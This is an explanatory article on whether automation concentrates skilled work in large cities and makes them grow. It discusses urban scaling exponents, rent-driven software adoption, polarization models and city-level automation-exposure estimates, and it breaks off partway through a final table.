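# Automation and the concentration of skilled work in large cities

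## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that workers used to do. It changes how many clerks, assemblers and engineers a country employs, and may change where they work. When software replaces clerks, do large cities gain a larger share of the country's skilled jobs, and do they grow faster than small cities?

Since 1990, front-office jobs such as secretary and back-office jobs such as billing have fallen by more than 50 per cent as a share of all US jobs, according to *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024). Expensive cities lost such work faster than cheap ones. In 1990, cities with high rents tended to have a larger share of bookkeepers, administrative assistants and data-entry clerks, but by 2015 they tended to have a smaller share, according to *IT investment and the earnings distribution*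 (2026), the American Economic Association's summary of research by Jan Eeckhout, Christoph Hedtrich and Roberto Pinheiro. Expensive cities are often but not always large, and the loss of clerks does not by itself show which jobs, if any, replaced them.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

High-skill work here means professional, managerial and technical jobs, though studies draw the line variously by pay, education or the tasks involved. A specialised occupation, such as chemist, relies on a narrow set of skills that few other jobs use. Writers on cities and automation often run together three claims about such work:

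- The gap claim: larger cities have a higher share of specialised, high-skill work.
- The widening claim: automation raised that share more in larger cities than in smaller ones.
- The growth claim: automation made large cities grow faster than small ones, in population or in jobs.

If 30 per cent of workers in a large city and 20 per cent in a small city have high-skill jobs, the gap claim holds. If both cities then replace clerks with the same software, the high-skill share might rise by three points in each, to 33 and 23 per cent. Automation would have made both cities more skilled, but the gap would still be ten points, so the widening claim would fail.

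Suppose instead that the shares move to 38 and 22 per cent, and that software is the only cause. The widening claim holds, but the growth claim may not. If 80,000 new high-skill jobs in the large city replace 80,000 clerical ones, the city still has a million workers. If high rents also push call centres and warehouses out to the small city, that city may grow by a tenth while the large one does not grow.

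The gap can also widen for reasons unrelated to automation. Firms may move routine work abroad, or a strong local university may draw engineers to a city and also lead its firms to buy software early. The university would then be a confounder, a third factor that links software and engineers even if neither affects the other. Davis, Mengus and Michalski (2020), in *Labor Market Polarization and The Great Urban Divergence*, use "great urban divergence" for this widening, whatever its cause, in which cities that were already more skilled, typically the larger ones, become more so.

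### Routine tasks and polarization

The usual account of how automation changes the mix of jobs starts from tasks, because a machine rarely takes over everything a worker does. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. "Routine" here does not mean dull or easy. Moving a windshield into place on an assembly line is a routine manual task, and much of a bookkeeper's or telephone operator's work consists of routine cognitive tasks. Driving through city traffic was nonroutine because nobody could write down the rules, even though most adults can do it. Machine-learning systems have since managed it by inferring patterns from data, so this boundary between routine and nonroutine tasks fits late twentieth-century computers better than current AI.

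Autor and colleagues argue that computers substitute for workers in routine tasks and make workers more productive in nonroutine ones. A lawyer with a searchable database does better research, for example, and a manager with timely figures makes better decisions. In US data for 1960 to 1998, they found that routine work began to give way to nonroutine analytic and interactive work in the 1970s, mostly in industries that were computerising fast. The shifts were small in the 1960s, before computers had spread. Because these results are national, broken down by industry and occupation, they give a reason to expect automation to favour skilled work but don't indicate which cities that work will be in.

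Polarization is a fall in the share of middle-paid jobs while the shares of high-paid and low-paid jobs rise. Automation became part of the explanation because many routine jobs paid middling wages. In *Lousy and lovely jobs*, Goos and Manning (2007) found this pattern in Britain from 1975 onwards. They thought the loss of routine tasks explained it better than the older idea that technology favours the more educated, though they allowed that other factors might also matter. Deming and colleagues found that polarization no longer describes the United States, where the shares of both low-paid and middle-paid jobs have recently fallen while the share of high-paid jobs has risen.

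A country can polarize without changing the gap between its cities if large and small cities lose middle-paid jobs at the same rate and replace them with the same mix of jobs. A large city can also polarize strongly while gaining as many cleaners and waiters as engineers. A count of lost clerical jobs is therefore weak evidence that the gap is widening unless it comes with a count of the jobs gained.

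### Cities and the advantages of size

The usual unit in these studies is the metropolitan area, which consists of a city and the surrounding places whose residents commute to it. Municipal borders would be misleading because a programmer may live in a suburb and work downtown, in a separate municipality that shares the same labour market.

Skilled work might gather in large metropolitan areas even without automation, because of agglomeration economies. Glaeser (2010), in the *Introduction* to *Agglomeration Economics*, defined these as the benefits that arise when firms and people locate near one another. Duranton and Puga, in a handbook chapter on the theory, grouped their sources into sharing, matching and learning. Firms in a large city can share a specialist supplier that none of them could keep in business alone. Chemists and their employers have more options there, so they are likely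 to find better matches. People also pick up skills and ideas from others in their trade. All three plausibly matter more for a chemist than for a cashier, whose skills are in demand nearly everywhere.

*Urban Scaling Laws*, a review by Ribeiro and Netto (2024), collects estimates suggesting that doubling a city's size may raise productivity by 3 to 8 per cent. This modest advantage predates the computer, so any test of the widening claim has to separate the effect of automation from the concentration that already existed.

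### The scaling formula

Researchers who compare cities of many sizes often summarise the pattern with a power law:

Y = Y₀N^β

In the formula Y = Y₀N^β, N is a city's population and Y is a total such as wages paid, patents filed or chemists employed. Y₀ is a constant that sets the general level. The scaling exponent β is the approximate percentage by which Y is higher when N is one per cent higher. If β is 1, the amount per head is the same in cities of all sizes. If β is above 1, the total is superlinear and the amount per head is higher in larger cities. If β is below 1, the total is sublinear and the amount per head is lower in larger cities. On a graph with logarithmic axes the formula becomes a straight line with slope β, so an ordinary linear regression can estimate β.

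The one-per-cent rule works only for small differences. For a city twice as large, the formula gives Y₀(2N)^β, which is 2^β times the original total. With β = 1.39, that is 2.62 times as many jobs. The total number of workers only doubles, so the group's share of workers is 2.62 ÷ 2 = 1.31 times as large, or about 31 per cent higher. In general, the share is proportional to N^(β−1).

The exponents in the table come from *Small cities face greater impact from automation* (Frank, Sun and colleagues, 2018), which compares US cities. The formula gives the other columns.

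| Job group | β | Jobs in a city twice as large | Share of workers, city twice as large | Share of workers, city ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly specialised (mathematicians, chemists) | 1.39 | × 2.62 | up 31% | up 145% |
| Managerial | 1.08 | × 2.11 | up 6% | up 20% |
| Entertainment and service | 0.94 | × 1.92 | down 4% | down 13% |

The percentages are relative to the group's own share, so they can look larger than they are. If specialised workers make up 1 per cent of a city of 100,000 workers, the formula puts them at 1.31 per cent in a city of 200,000 and at about 2.5 per cent in a city of a million. Small differences in β also compound as city size increases. In a city ten times as large, a β of 1.08 gives a fifth more managers per worker, while a β of 1.39 gives more than twice as many chemists per worker.

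The arithmetic is exact here because Frank and colleagues measured a city's size by its total employment. When N is population, the calculation must also account for how employment varies with population, but the two are nearly proportional.

An exponent measures ratios, so it can change even when the gap in percentage points does not. In the imaginary pair of cities, the shares moved from 30 and 20 per cent to 33 and 23. The gap stayed at ten points, but the ratio between the shares fell from 1.50 to 1.43, and the exponent that fits the two cities would fall from about 1.18 to 1.16. One researcher could report no change and another a slight narrowing from the same figures. A finding that the gap widened is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the gap was measured in percentage points or as a ratio.

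### Where urban scaling came from

Biologists have long used the formula. A mammal's metabolic rate rises roughly with the three-quarter power of its body mass, so a large animal needs less energy per gram than a small one. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) asked whether cities follow similar rules. They assembled data mostly for US metropolitan areas, with some for Europe and China, and found that exponents fell into three groups. Infrastructure was sublinear, with exponents around 0.8, so larger cities had fewer petrol stations and less road surface per resident. Things that each person needs one of, such as a job or a home, had exponents close to 1. Wealth and invention were superlinear, with exponents above 1.

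For the United States, the exponent was 1.12 for total wages, 1.27 for new patents and 1.34 for private research and development jobs. At those exponents, a city twice as large would have about 9 per cent more wages, 21 per cent more patents and 27 per cent more research jobs per resident. Total employment had an exponent of 1.01, so people in large cities were more likely to work in research but hardly more likely to have a job at all.

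That contrast suggested a link to automation, although Bettencourt and colleagues did not measure automation. The jobs that scaled most steeply were ones that Autor and colleagues would class as nonroutine. If computers replace routine work and assist nonroutine work, large cities stand to lose relatively less and gain more. Frank and colleagues later combined the two lines of research and noted that their exponent of 1.39 for specialised jobs was close to the earlier 1.34 for research jobs. The inference is reasonable, but it uses the location of jobs to predict what technology will do to them. The exponents are equally consistent with chemists having gathered in large cities long before computers were in use.

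The 2007 paper also contains an argument about growth. Its authors supposed that a city spends its resources on maintaining its residents, at a cost R each, and on adding new ones, at a cost E each. Setting the resources Y₀N^β equal to that spending and dividing through by N gives the city's growth rate:

(1/N)(dN/dt) = (Y₀/E)N^(β−1) − R/E

When β = 1, N drops out of the right-hand side and every city grows at the same percentage rate. When β is below 1, growth slows as a city gets larger, and eventually stops. When β is above 1, larger cities grow faster, and each city's growth accelerates until resources run short. Only a major innovation can then prevent stagnation or collapse. As evidence, Bettencourt and colleagues pointed to New York, where slowdowns separated periods of accelerating population growth.

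This equation has no term for automation, so it does not by itself show that automation makes large cities grow by raising their output. It also assumes that a city turns its surplus into new residents, but in a city that restricts building, the surplus may lead to higher rents instead. The record of one city is also weak evidence for a rule about all of them. Even the starting point is uncertain, because a superlinear exponent may reflect wealth that has concentrated in a country's largest cities rather than any gain from size itself, as Ribeiro and Netto observe. In *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, Altmann (2024) attributes most of the long-running disputes over such laws to differences in method and interpretation, not to new data.

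### What kinds of evidence can test each claim

Autor and colleagues said they would have liked to compare two identical, self-contained economies after the price of computing collapsed in only one of them. Nobody can run this experiment on countries or cities, so researchers use partial substitutes.

Cross-sectional studies compare many cities at one date, so they are well suited to testing the gap claim but cannot show change over time. Longitudinal studies follow the same cities over time, and their results often complicate the cross-sectional findings. In *Scaling trajectories of cities*, Keuschnigg (2019) tracked wages in 73 Swedish labour markets from 1990 to 2012 and found that only the dominant cities reliably followed the superlinear path that cross-sectional data would predict for all cities.

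Records of cities' job mix over decades can establish whether the gap widened, and when. Davis and colleagues found that losses of middle-paid jobs in France between 1994 and 2015 were largest in the large cities, which had relatively few of these jobs to begin with. They allow for both automation and offshoring as causes, and job records alone cannot establish how much each contributed.

Testing whether automation caused the concentration of skilled work requires data on the technology itself. One study, summarised by the AEA, used an economic model and data on information technology spending at more than 200,000 US workplaces. It attributed about 30 per cent of the relative decline of routine cognitive jobs in expensive cities to falling technology prices. This is direct evidence about routine jobs such as clerical work, but only indirect evidence about the share of high-skill jobs. Other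 researchers look for an instrument, a source of variation in automation that they assume affects a city's jobs only through automation. The claim that automation affects city growth requires the most evidence: a measure of automation for each city, a record of its later population or employment, and a way to rule out that cities already growing were the first to automate.

Sorting is the tendency of more skilled or better-paid people to move to particular cities or stay in them. A city's average skill or pay can rise because its residents improved or because different people moved in, and only the histories of individual workers can distinguish the two. Total wages also depend on how many people work. *Urban scaling and the regional divide* (Keuschnigg, Mutgan and Hedström, 2019) reports that men's total wages in Sweden scaled with city population with an exponent of 1.082, but nearly half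 of the excess over 1 came from more people being in work rather than from higher pay per worker.

Generative AI needs separate evidence because it affects more than routine tasks. Liu et al. (2025), in a paper for the Brookings Institution, argue that AI substitutes mainly for cognitive tasks and will shift demand towards occupations with lower education and lower pay, the reverse of what earlier technologies did. If they are right, the cities with the most skilled work may have to adjust the most. Most of the early research relies on exposure, a score for how much of a job's work a technology could do or change, which does not measure job losses.

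## Economic models of why automation would, or would not, concentrate skilled work

Economists have built several competing models of why cheaper machines would change large and small cities differently. Firms in large cities may automate first because wages are higher there. Or the same machines may arrive in every city at once, but the workers they displace may have better alternatives in large cities. Skilled work may also gather in large cities for reasons unrelated to machines. Testing each explanation requires different data, and a pattern that fits one often fits the others too.

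### High rents as a reason to automate

Eeckhout, Hedtrich and Pinheiro (2021), in *IT and Urban Polarization*, start from the premise that software costs a firm about the same anywhere, because it can be delivered and supported remotely. The firm has to hire its bookkeepers locally, however, and their wages depend partly on local housing costs. In a column on the same research, *Inequality is an urban affair, and it's due to new tech* (2021), they estimate that US wages rise by about 4.5 per cent with each doubling of city size. On that basis, average wages in New York are about 35 per cent higher than in Janesville, Wisconsin, which has 163,000 people.

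In the model, firms in a productive city get more output from the same workers and machines, so they try to hire more people. Newcomers bid up the price of housing, and firms then have to pay higher wages to keep workers from leaving for somewhere cheaper. Workers spend a constant share α of their income on housing, so the value to them of a wage w, in a city where housing costs p, is proportional to w/p^α. If identical workers can move freely, that value must be the same in every city. If α is 0.3 and housing costs twice as much in the large city, for example, wages there must be 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23 times as high. The price of software does not rise with local housing costs, so software is cheapest relative to labour where housing is most expensive.

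Eeckhout and colleagues first prove results for a simple case with two cities, which have equal and fixed amounts of housing, and three kinds of worker. Software can do the work of the middle-skilled kind. The more productive city ends up with more expensive housing, more software and more workers of every kind. If the value of an extra worker also falls off at the same rate for all three kinds, high-skill and low-skill workers each make up a larger share of that city's workforce than of the other's.

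That last result only partly supports the widening claim. In the simple case, software reduces the share of mid-skilled workers in the large city's workforce, so engineers make up a larger share, but so do cleaners. Whether skilled work in particular concentrates depends on how software affects engineers, and to work that out, the model needs a measure of how easily firms can replace each kind of worker.

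This measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a firm raises its software per worker in an occupation when the wage rises by one per cent relative to the price of software. In the full model each occupation has its own σ, and firms choose

k/m = (Aw/r)^σ

where k is software, m is labour, w is the wage, r is the price of software and A is the productivity of software relative to labour. According to the AEA summary, the published version of the research puts σ at 2.5 for routine cognitive jobs such as bookkeeper and at 0.87 for nonroutine cognitive jobs such as engineer. If wages are 20 per cent higher in a large city, its firms will have 1.2^2.5 = 1.58 times as much software per bookkeeper as firms in a small city, but only 1.2^0.87 = 1.17 times as much per engineer. For each dollar of wages they will spend 31 per cent more on software for bookkeeping and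 about 2 per cent less on software for engineering.

When software gets cheaper, firms in the expensive city therefore cut routine jobs the most and keep the workers whom software makes more productive. But if a design program lets one engineer do the work of two, a firm may want fewer engineers unless it also wants much more engineering. The outcome depends on σ and on how easily firms can substitute one occupation's output for another's.

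A hypothetical example shows the order in which firms adopt automation. Suppose a routine worker costs a firm 40,000 a year in a small city and 55,000 in a large one, a gap close to that between Janesville and New York, and one software licence can do the worker's whole job.

| Yearly price of the software | Firms in the large city | Firms in the small city |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | keep the worker | keep the worker |
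| 50,000 | buy the software | keep the worker |
| 35,000 | buy the software | buy the software |

While the price of the software is between 55,000 and 40,000, automation and the loss of routine jobs occur only in the large city. Once the price falls below 40,000, adoption is the same in both cities. A researcher who compares them only during the years when they differ will mistake the large city's earlier adoption for a permanent difference.

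Real firms don't switch all at once. In the full model, the expensive city keeps more software per routine worker as long as its wages stay higher, however cheap software becomes. But the percentage-point difference between the cities has to shrink as routine work runs out everywhere, because a city cannot lose more routine jobs than it has. Skilled work might still stay concentrated if the engineers who had moved to the large city by then made it more attractive to other engineers. Eeckhout and colleagues leave this possibility out because they treat each city's productivity as given.

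The model predicts early automation in expensive cities, which are the large ones in the simple case only because both cities have the same amount of housing. A large city surrounded by cheap building land might pay little more than a small one, so its firms would have little reason to automate early. The same reasoning applies to skilled work. If new software has a high σ for analysts or lawyers, firms in expensive cities would replace them first. Eeckhout and colleagues accept this and note that further automation of cognitive tasks could reverse the pattern of recent decades.

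High rents are one of several reasons why cheap software might favour large cities. Another is firm size. Eckert, Ganapati and Walsh argue in *Urban-Biased Growth* that cheaper IT benefits large firms most, and that the gains have gone to large business-services firms in dense cities.

### Why firms automate middle-paid tasks first

The comparison between a wage and the price of a machine also applies across jobs within a single city. In *Automation and Polarization*, Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026) rank tasks from simple to complex and let firms assign each one to a machine or a worker. Low-skill workers do the simple tasks, high-skill workers do the complex ones, and pay rises with skill.

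In an interview, LMU Munich's *Automation and Polarization* (2026), Loebbing explained why firms start by automating tasks in the middle of the wage range. Replacing the lowest-paid workers with a machine saves a firm very little, and the highest-paid workers still outperform the machine. Workers in the middle earn enough to be worth replacing and do tasks that a machine can manage. Acemoglu and Loebbing call this pattern interior automation. As machines improve, they take over tasks above and below the ones automated first, and the displaced workers move towards the bottom and top of the range.

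This adds wages to the explanation by Autor and colleagues, which stresses explicit rules. Bookkeeping may have been automated early both because programmers could write down its rules and because bookkeepers earned enough to justify the expense of programming. The two explanations imply different effects when wages change. Acemoglu and Loebbing find that interior automation requires low wages at the bottom, so a minimum wage makes it less likely and can lead firms to automate simple, low-paid tasks instead.

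Their analysis concerns a national labour market, but combined with the argument about rents, it also has an implication for cities. High rents work somewhat like a local minimum wage, because an employer in an expensive city has to pay even a cleaner enough to live within reach. A cleaning robot that costs more than a cleaner in a small city may therefore cost less than one in a large city. Once machines are good enough for such work, large cities could lose low-paid jobs before small ones do. The high-skill share of their workforce would then rise even if the number of high-skilled workers stayed the same.

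How soon that might happen depends on how productive the machines become. In the 2022 working paper, Acemoglu and Loebbing showed that a large enough rise in the productivity of capital eventually moves automation from middle-skill to low-skill tasks. Loebbing suggested in the interview that powerful AI could cause this shift and that the lowest-paid workers would face the highest risk of displacement, though he called this part of the work more speculative. Liu et al. expect the opposite, with AI shifting demand towards lower-paid occupations. The disagreement is about which tasks AI does cheaply, which Acemoglu and Loebbing's model takes as given.

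### One fall in price, different effects in every city

In the rent model, large cities automate more. In other models, cities are equally exposed to the new machines but their workers have different options. These models build on Autor and Dorn (2013), a paper on the growth of low-skill service work in the United States that put computers, routine workers and several cities into one framework. As computers get cheaper, firms replace routine workers, who move into manual services such as cleaning and catering. Skilled workers become more valuable and can move between cities, while less skilled workers stay where they are.

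The cities in that model differ only in how heavily their industries rely on routine rather than skilled labour. When computers become cheaper, the cities that started with the most routine work therefore have the largest losses of routine jobs and the largest gains in skilled jobs. Nothing in the model makes one city larger than another, so, as Davis and colleagues point out, it cannot predict how large and small cities will differ. They add that it holds the national number of skilled workers constant, so one city can gain skilled workers only if another loses them, and that in the long run all skilled workers end up in a single city.

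Davis and colleagues built their own model to account for French records in which middle-paid jobs declined in nearly every city, but most in the large ones. They keep the idea that a machine replaces middle-paid work and complements work at both ends. They then let people of every skill level choose both a city and a job. A person's pay in a given city and job is the product of four things:

pay = A × H × T × p

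Here A is the city's productivity in that kind of job, H is the person's own productivity in it, T falls with distance from the city's best location, and p is the price of what the job produces. People choose the option that leaves them with the most after rent.

The results depend mostly on two assumptions. The first is that skilled people are better at every job, with their greatest advantage in high-paid ones. The second is that large cities are more productive in every kind of job, also with their greatest advantage in high-paid ones. French wage data suggest that the advantage of large cities over small ones is about 8.6 per cent in high-paid jobs, 5.9 per cent in middle-paid ones and 3.7 per cent in low-paid ones.

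Each city therefore has a cut-off, a skill level above which a high-paid job pays better than a middle-paid one. The cut-off is lower in the large city, because the city adds more to a person's output in high-paid work. Someone of moderate ability might earn most as a technician in the small city and as a manager in the large one. A second cut-off, between low-paid and middle-paid jobs, works the same way. The most skilled people live only in the large city, because they could not earn as much at any location in the small one.

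If the price of machines falls in the model, middle-paid work becomes less valuable relative to the other two kinds in every city at once, because cities trade what they produce. Workers at the top of the middle group switch to high-paid jobs, and those at the bottom switch to low-paid ones. Davis and colleagues prove that the middle-paid share falls in every city, whatever exact numbers are used in the model.

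They cannot prove as generally that the gap between cities widens. Whether it does depends on how many people are close to each cut-off, and they show that it widens by simulation and under extra assumptions about productivity. In an invented example, skill follows the same bell curve in both cities, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and people take high-paid jobs if their skill is above 1.0 in the large city or above 1.4 in the small one. Cheaper machines then lower both cut-offs by 0.3.

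| | Large city | Small city | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-paid share before | 15.9% | 8.1% | 7.8 | 1.96 |
| High-paid share after | 24.2% | 13.6% | 10.6 | 1.78 |

The cut-offs move by the same amount in both cities, but a larger share of people change jobs in the large city because skill follows a bell curve, with more people between 0.7 and 1.0 than between 1.1 and 1.4. The gap between the two cities' shares of high-paid jobs grows by more than a third in percentage points, but the ratio of the shares falls. The scaling exponent for high-paid jobs would therefore fall too, even though the mechanism works as Davis and colleagues describe.

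When they fitted the model to French wages and simulated the price change, the gap between large and small cities in the share of high-paid jobs widened by 17 percentage points, compared with 8 in the French records. They attribute the excess to factors the model leaves out, such as zoning, social housing and services that people have to buy locally, which limit how far real cities specialise. The model is more accurate for middle-paid jobs, whose share it predicts will fall by 7 points more in large cities than in small ones, compared with an actual difference of 6.

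The fit is weak evidence about automation in particular, however, because the machine in the model could equally be an imported component made cheaper by lower trade barriers. Davis and colleagues also assume the large city's advantage in high-paid work, so the gap claim is a premise of the model, which explains only how a shock adds to that advantage.

### Activities that need many inputs at once

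That advantage might come from having the right mix of inputs. Gomez-Lievano, Patterson-Lomba and Hausmann (2016), in *Explaining the Prevalence, Scaling and Variance of Urban Phenomena*, propose that complex activities need many complementary inputs, and that large cities are more likely to have them all. A drug laboratory, for example, needs chemists, instrument technicians, patent lawyers, reliable suppliers and a responsive regulator. If any of these is missing, the others are of little use.

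An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a small city has any given input with a probability of 0.8 and a large city with a probability of 0.9. If an activity needs two inputs, the chance that both are available is 64 per cent in the small city and 81 per cent in the large one, or about 1.3 times as high. If it needs ten, the chances are 11 and 35 per cent, more than three times as high in the large city.

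Gomez-Lievano and colleagues derive the scaling exponent from the same idea. Let M be the number of inputs that could matter for an activity. A person needs any one of them from the city with probability q, and the city provides any one of them with probability r. An input stands in the person's way if the person needs it and the city lacks it, which happens with probability q(1 − r). The chance that none of the M inputs does so is

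[1 − q(1 − r)]^M ≈ e^(−Mq(1−r))

and the approximation is good when q(1 − r) is small. In a city of N people, the expected number engaged in the activity is N times this probability:

Y = N e^(−Mq(1−r))

The remaining step is to say how r depends on city size. Gomez-Lievano and colleagues assume that variety grows with the logarithm of population, r = a + b ln N, so that each doubling of a city adds the same amount to r. They give a reason for this in terms of sampling: common inputs turn up almost everywhere, while rarer ones appear only in larger cities. Putting the expression for r into the formula for Y gives

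Y = e^(−Mq(1−a)) × N^(1 + Mbq)

This is the power law Y = Y₀N^β, with β = 1 + Mbq. An activity that needs more inputs from the city has a higher exponent β and a lower constant Y₀, so complex activities should be rare and concentrated in large cities.

Under this formula, the exponents that Frank and colleagues estimated can be read as measures of complexity. The exponent was 1.39 for chemists and mathematicians and 1.08 for managers. The excess over 1 is about five times as large for the first group, so if M and b are the same for both, chemists and mathematicians need about five times as many of their inputs from the city. That seems plausible, though nobody has counted the inputs. The formula cannot produce the exponent of 0.94 found for entertainment and service jobs, because M, b and q are all positive and β therefore cannot fall below 1. Explaining why certain jobs are relatively scarce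 in large cities would require an addition to the model.

Gomez-Lievano and colleagues tested the theory on 43 activities and conditions in US metropolitan areas, including employment, patents, crime and infectious disease. For each, they used the figure for one randomly chosen city to predict a range for every other city, then checked how many cities fell within their range. The theory also predicts that complex activities vary a lot between cities of the same size, so the ranges for these can span a factor of a hundred. Ranges that wide do not test the theory severely for skilled jobs.

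The formula does not include automation, and adding it can have opposite effects depending on what the software does. If software supplies an input that was missing in many places, raising a by the same amount in every city, the number of chemists per head rises in the same proportion everywhere and β does not change. If software instead frees people from needing local inputs, as when an online database replaces a research library, q falls, which lowers β, and skilled work spreads out. If software takes over the simple parts of a job and leaves the parts that draw on many specialists, q rises and skilled work concentrates. The model therefore explains the gap claim well but leaves the widening claim open.

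It also describes cities at a single moment. Gomez-Lievano and colleagues say they leave out supply and demand, and migration between cities. A small city that doubles in population won't necessarily gain the inputs of a city that has long been that size.

### Headquarters in one city, factories in another

Skilled work can concentrate in large cities even if machines don't replace any workers. In *From Sectoral to Functional Urban Specialisation*, Duranton and Puga (2005) model a firm with a headquarters and a factory. Keeping the two together makes the factory easier to manage. But a headquarters gains from being near lawyers, advertisers, banks and consultants, who serve firms in every industry, while a factory gains from being near suppliers to its own industry.

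As long as managing at a distance is expensive, firms keep their headquarters and factories in one place, and cities specialise by industry, one in textiles and another in machinery. Once it becomes cheap enough, firms separate them, and cities specialise by function instead. Headquarters from all industries gather in a few large business centres, where they share service firms, and factories gather in smaller cities, where land and labour are cheaper.

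Suppose two firms each employ 100 managers and 900 production workers, one firm in a large city and the other in a small one. Managers hold a tenth of these jobs in each city. The firms then bring all their managers together in the large city and move 100 production jobs to the small one, so each city still has 1,000 jobs. The managerial share is now 20 per cent in the large city and zero in the small one, although the two firms employ the same people as before. A comparison of the cities' job mix would show the gap widening sharply and the large city losing routine jobs, just as the automation models predict.

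National job totals can help distinguish these explanations. Automation reduces the number of routine jobs in the country, while separating headquarters from factories only moves those jobs within it. The large national decline in secretarial and billing work since 1990 therefore suggests that relocation was not the only cause. National totals are less informative about factory work, because a firm that can manage a plant in a smaller city can often manage one abroad, and moving a plant abroad also lowers the national total.

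The two explanations also share a cause, which makes them harder to separate. The software that replaces an accounts clerk may be part of the same system that lets a manager run a plant 500 miles away. If a city's firms spend heavily on IT, they may be automating work, coordinating distant sites, or both, and the size of their IT budgets alone is not enough to tell which.

### When cheap communication spreads skilled work out

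The same fall in communication costs that helped concentrate skilled work might eventually disperse it. If it lets managers work far from their factories, it might also let engineers work far from each other.

This model is similar to the rent model, except that the employer compares two places for the same person. Suppose an engineer costs 120,000 in a large city and 95,000 in a small one. If working away from colleagues cuts the engineer's output by 30 per cent, the firm will hire in the large city. If better video calls and shared documents reduce the loss to 15 per cent, it will hire in the small city, since the break-even point is about 21 per cent. High rents therefore give firms a reason to move engineers elsewhere as well as to replace clerks. The gains from moving are largest for skilled jobs that are mostly cognitive, whereas a cleaner or a nurse has to be where the building or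 the patient is.

On this view, cheaper technology narrows the gap, and a scaling exponent for skilled jobs should fall over time. It may not fall far, however, because people who can keep up with more colleagues remotely may want to meet more of them in person. A specialist surgeon or tax lawyer in a large city can also use the same tools to reach clients in small ones, taking work from local practitioners. Whether distance matters less for the people who produce a service or for those who buy it is an empirical question, and the answer may differ by occupation. If a study finds no change in the gap, two real effects could be cancelling each other out.

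### Scarce housing and the growth claim

Even if automation makes large cities better places for skilled work, it need not make them grow. Greater demand to live in a city must lead to more homes, higher rents, or both.

Eeckhout and colleagues include this in their full model by letting the price of housing rise with the amount built:

p = φH^ε

where H is the quantity of housing, φ is a constant that differs between cities, and ε is the percentage by which the price rises when a city adds one per cent to its housing. They sort US cities into three groups by rent and take ε from earlier estimates that allow for both geography and building restrictions. It is about 0.49 in the cheapest group and 1.2 in the most expensive. Adding homes is thus more than twice as costly, in this sense, in the places where demand is strongest.

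Because people in the model spend a constant share of their income on housing, a 10 per cent rise in a city's total wages raises spending on housing by 10 per cent. In a cheap city, the housing supply then grows by about 6.6 per cent and prices rise by 3.2 per cent. In an expensive city, supply grows by only 4.4 per cent and prices rise by 5.3 per cent. If a city built no new housing, rents would rise by the full 10 per cent, landlords would gain, and the population might not change.

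In their working paper, Eeckhout and colleagues used a simulation to compare the US economy of 2015 with one in which IT cost as much as in 1990, before its price fell by about 65 per cent. The fall in price moved routine cognitive jobs out of expensive cities and nonroutine cognitive jobs into them, but it changed the relative size of expensive and cheap cities by well under one per cent. Over the same years, cheap cities actually gained a good deal of population relative to expensive ones, which the economists attribute partly to overall population growth and easier building in cheap places. The model therefore supports the claim that automation widens the difference between cities in the kinds of work they do, but gives almost no support to the claim that it makes expensive cities grow relative to cheap ones.

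Scarce housing may even help widen the gap. The models differ on this point because they treat rent differently. Eeckhout and colleagues assume that rent takes the same share of everyone's income, so high prices weigh equally on a clerk and a surgeon. Davis and colleagues assume that every household needs one home, so in any given location rent takes a larger share of the clerk's wage. The second assumption is closer to how most renters live. Where it holds, rising demand from skilled workers can push others out of a city that builds little, which raises the high-skill share without changing the number of residents.

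## Comparisons of large and small cities in a single year

Most of these models assume that large cities have some advantage in skilled work before automation begins. Job counts from a single year can show how big that advantage is. Some researchers have also tried to account for automation by assigning each job a forecast of how likely a machine is to take it over.

### A forecast applied city by city

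Frank and colleagues did this for the United States. They took official counts of about 700 occupations in 380 metropolitan areas in 2014. To each occupation they attached a score between 0 and 1, which the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated as the probability that computers could take over the job. A city's expected job impact is then the average score of its workers:

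E_m = Σ p_auto(j) × share_m(j)

Here p_auto(j) is the score of occupation j, share_m(j) is the fraction of workers in city m who have that occupation, and Σ means the sum over all occupations. If half of a city's workers have jobs with a score of 0.9 and the other half have jobs with a score of 0.3, E_m is 0.6, or 60 per cent.

Frank and colleagues use "impact" both for jobs that disappear and for jobs that stay but change in content, and they leave out any new jobs that the technology creates. An impact of 60 per cent is therefore not a forecast of 60 per cent unemployment. Their example is the cash machine, which made bank branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers in the country rose, although tellers spent more time on advice and less on counting money.

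The expected impact of automation ranged from 51 per cent in San Jose, California, to 73 per cent in Mayagüez, Puerto Rico. It was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in city size, or about one point lower for each doubling. It was 60 per cent for the 50 largest cities combined and 65 per cent for the 50 smallest.

The correlation between the impact of automation and the logarithm of city size was −0.53, so size accounts for 28 per cent of the variation between cities. Some cities in Frank and colleagues' ranking do not fit the trend. Ithaca in New York and Corvallis in Oregon, both small university towns, are among the 15 cities with the lowest impact. Las Vegas, which is far larger, ranks 360th of 380, counting from the lowest impact, and Los Angeles has almost the same figure as Anchorage.

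The size of the effect also depends on whose scores one uses. Frey and Osborne put 47 per cent of US jobs at high risk. A later study for the OECD rated the skills within jobs instead of whole jobs and put only 9 per cent at high risk. With the OECD scores, expected impact fell by only 1.24 points for each tenfold increase in city size, and the correlation was −0.26. Larger cities still had lower expected impact, but size accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation, so it is a poor predictor for any particular city.

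### Which jobs account for the difference

A five-point difference between large and small cities could come from many occupations, and the ones with the biggest differences in employment need not matter most. Frank and colleagues therefore split the difference between two cities, or groups of cities, m and n, into one contribution per occupation:

E_m − E_n = Σ (p_auto(j) − E_n) × (share_m(j) − share_n(j))

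The first bracket is positive if the job is riskier than the average job in n, and the second is positive if the job is more common in m. Subtracting E_n from every score does not change the total, because the differences in shares add up to zero, but it does make each job's contribution meaningful. If small cities have fewer software developers, other workers take their place, so the contribution depends on whether developers are safer than the average worker.

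The table applies the formula with small cities as m and large cities as n. The scores and shares are invented, but E_n has its actual value of 0.60.

| Occupation | Score | Share in small cities | Share in large cities | Contribution to the five-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 0.9 | 3.5% | 2.5% | +0.30 points |
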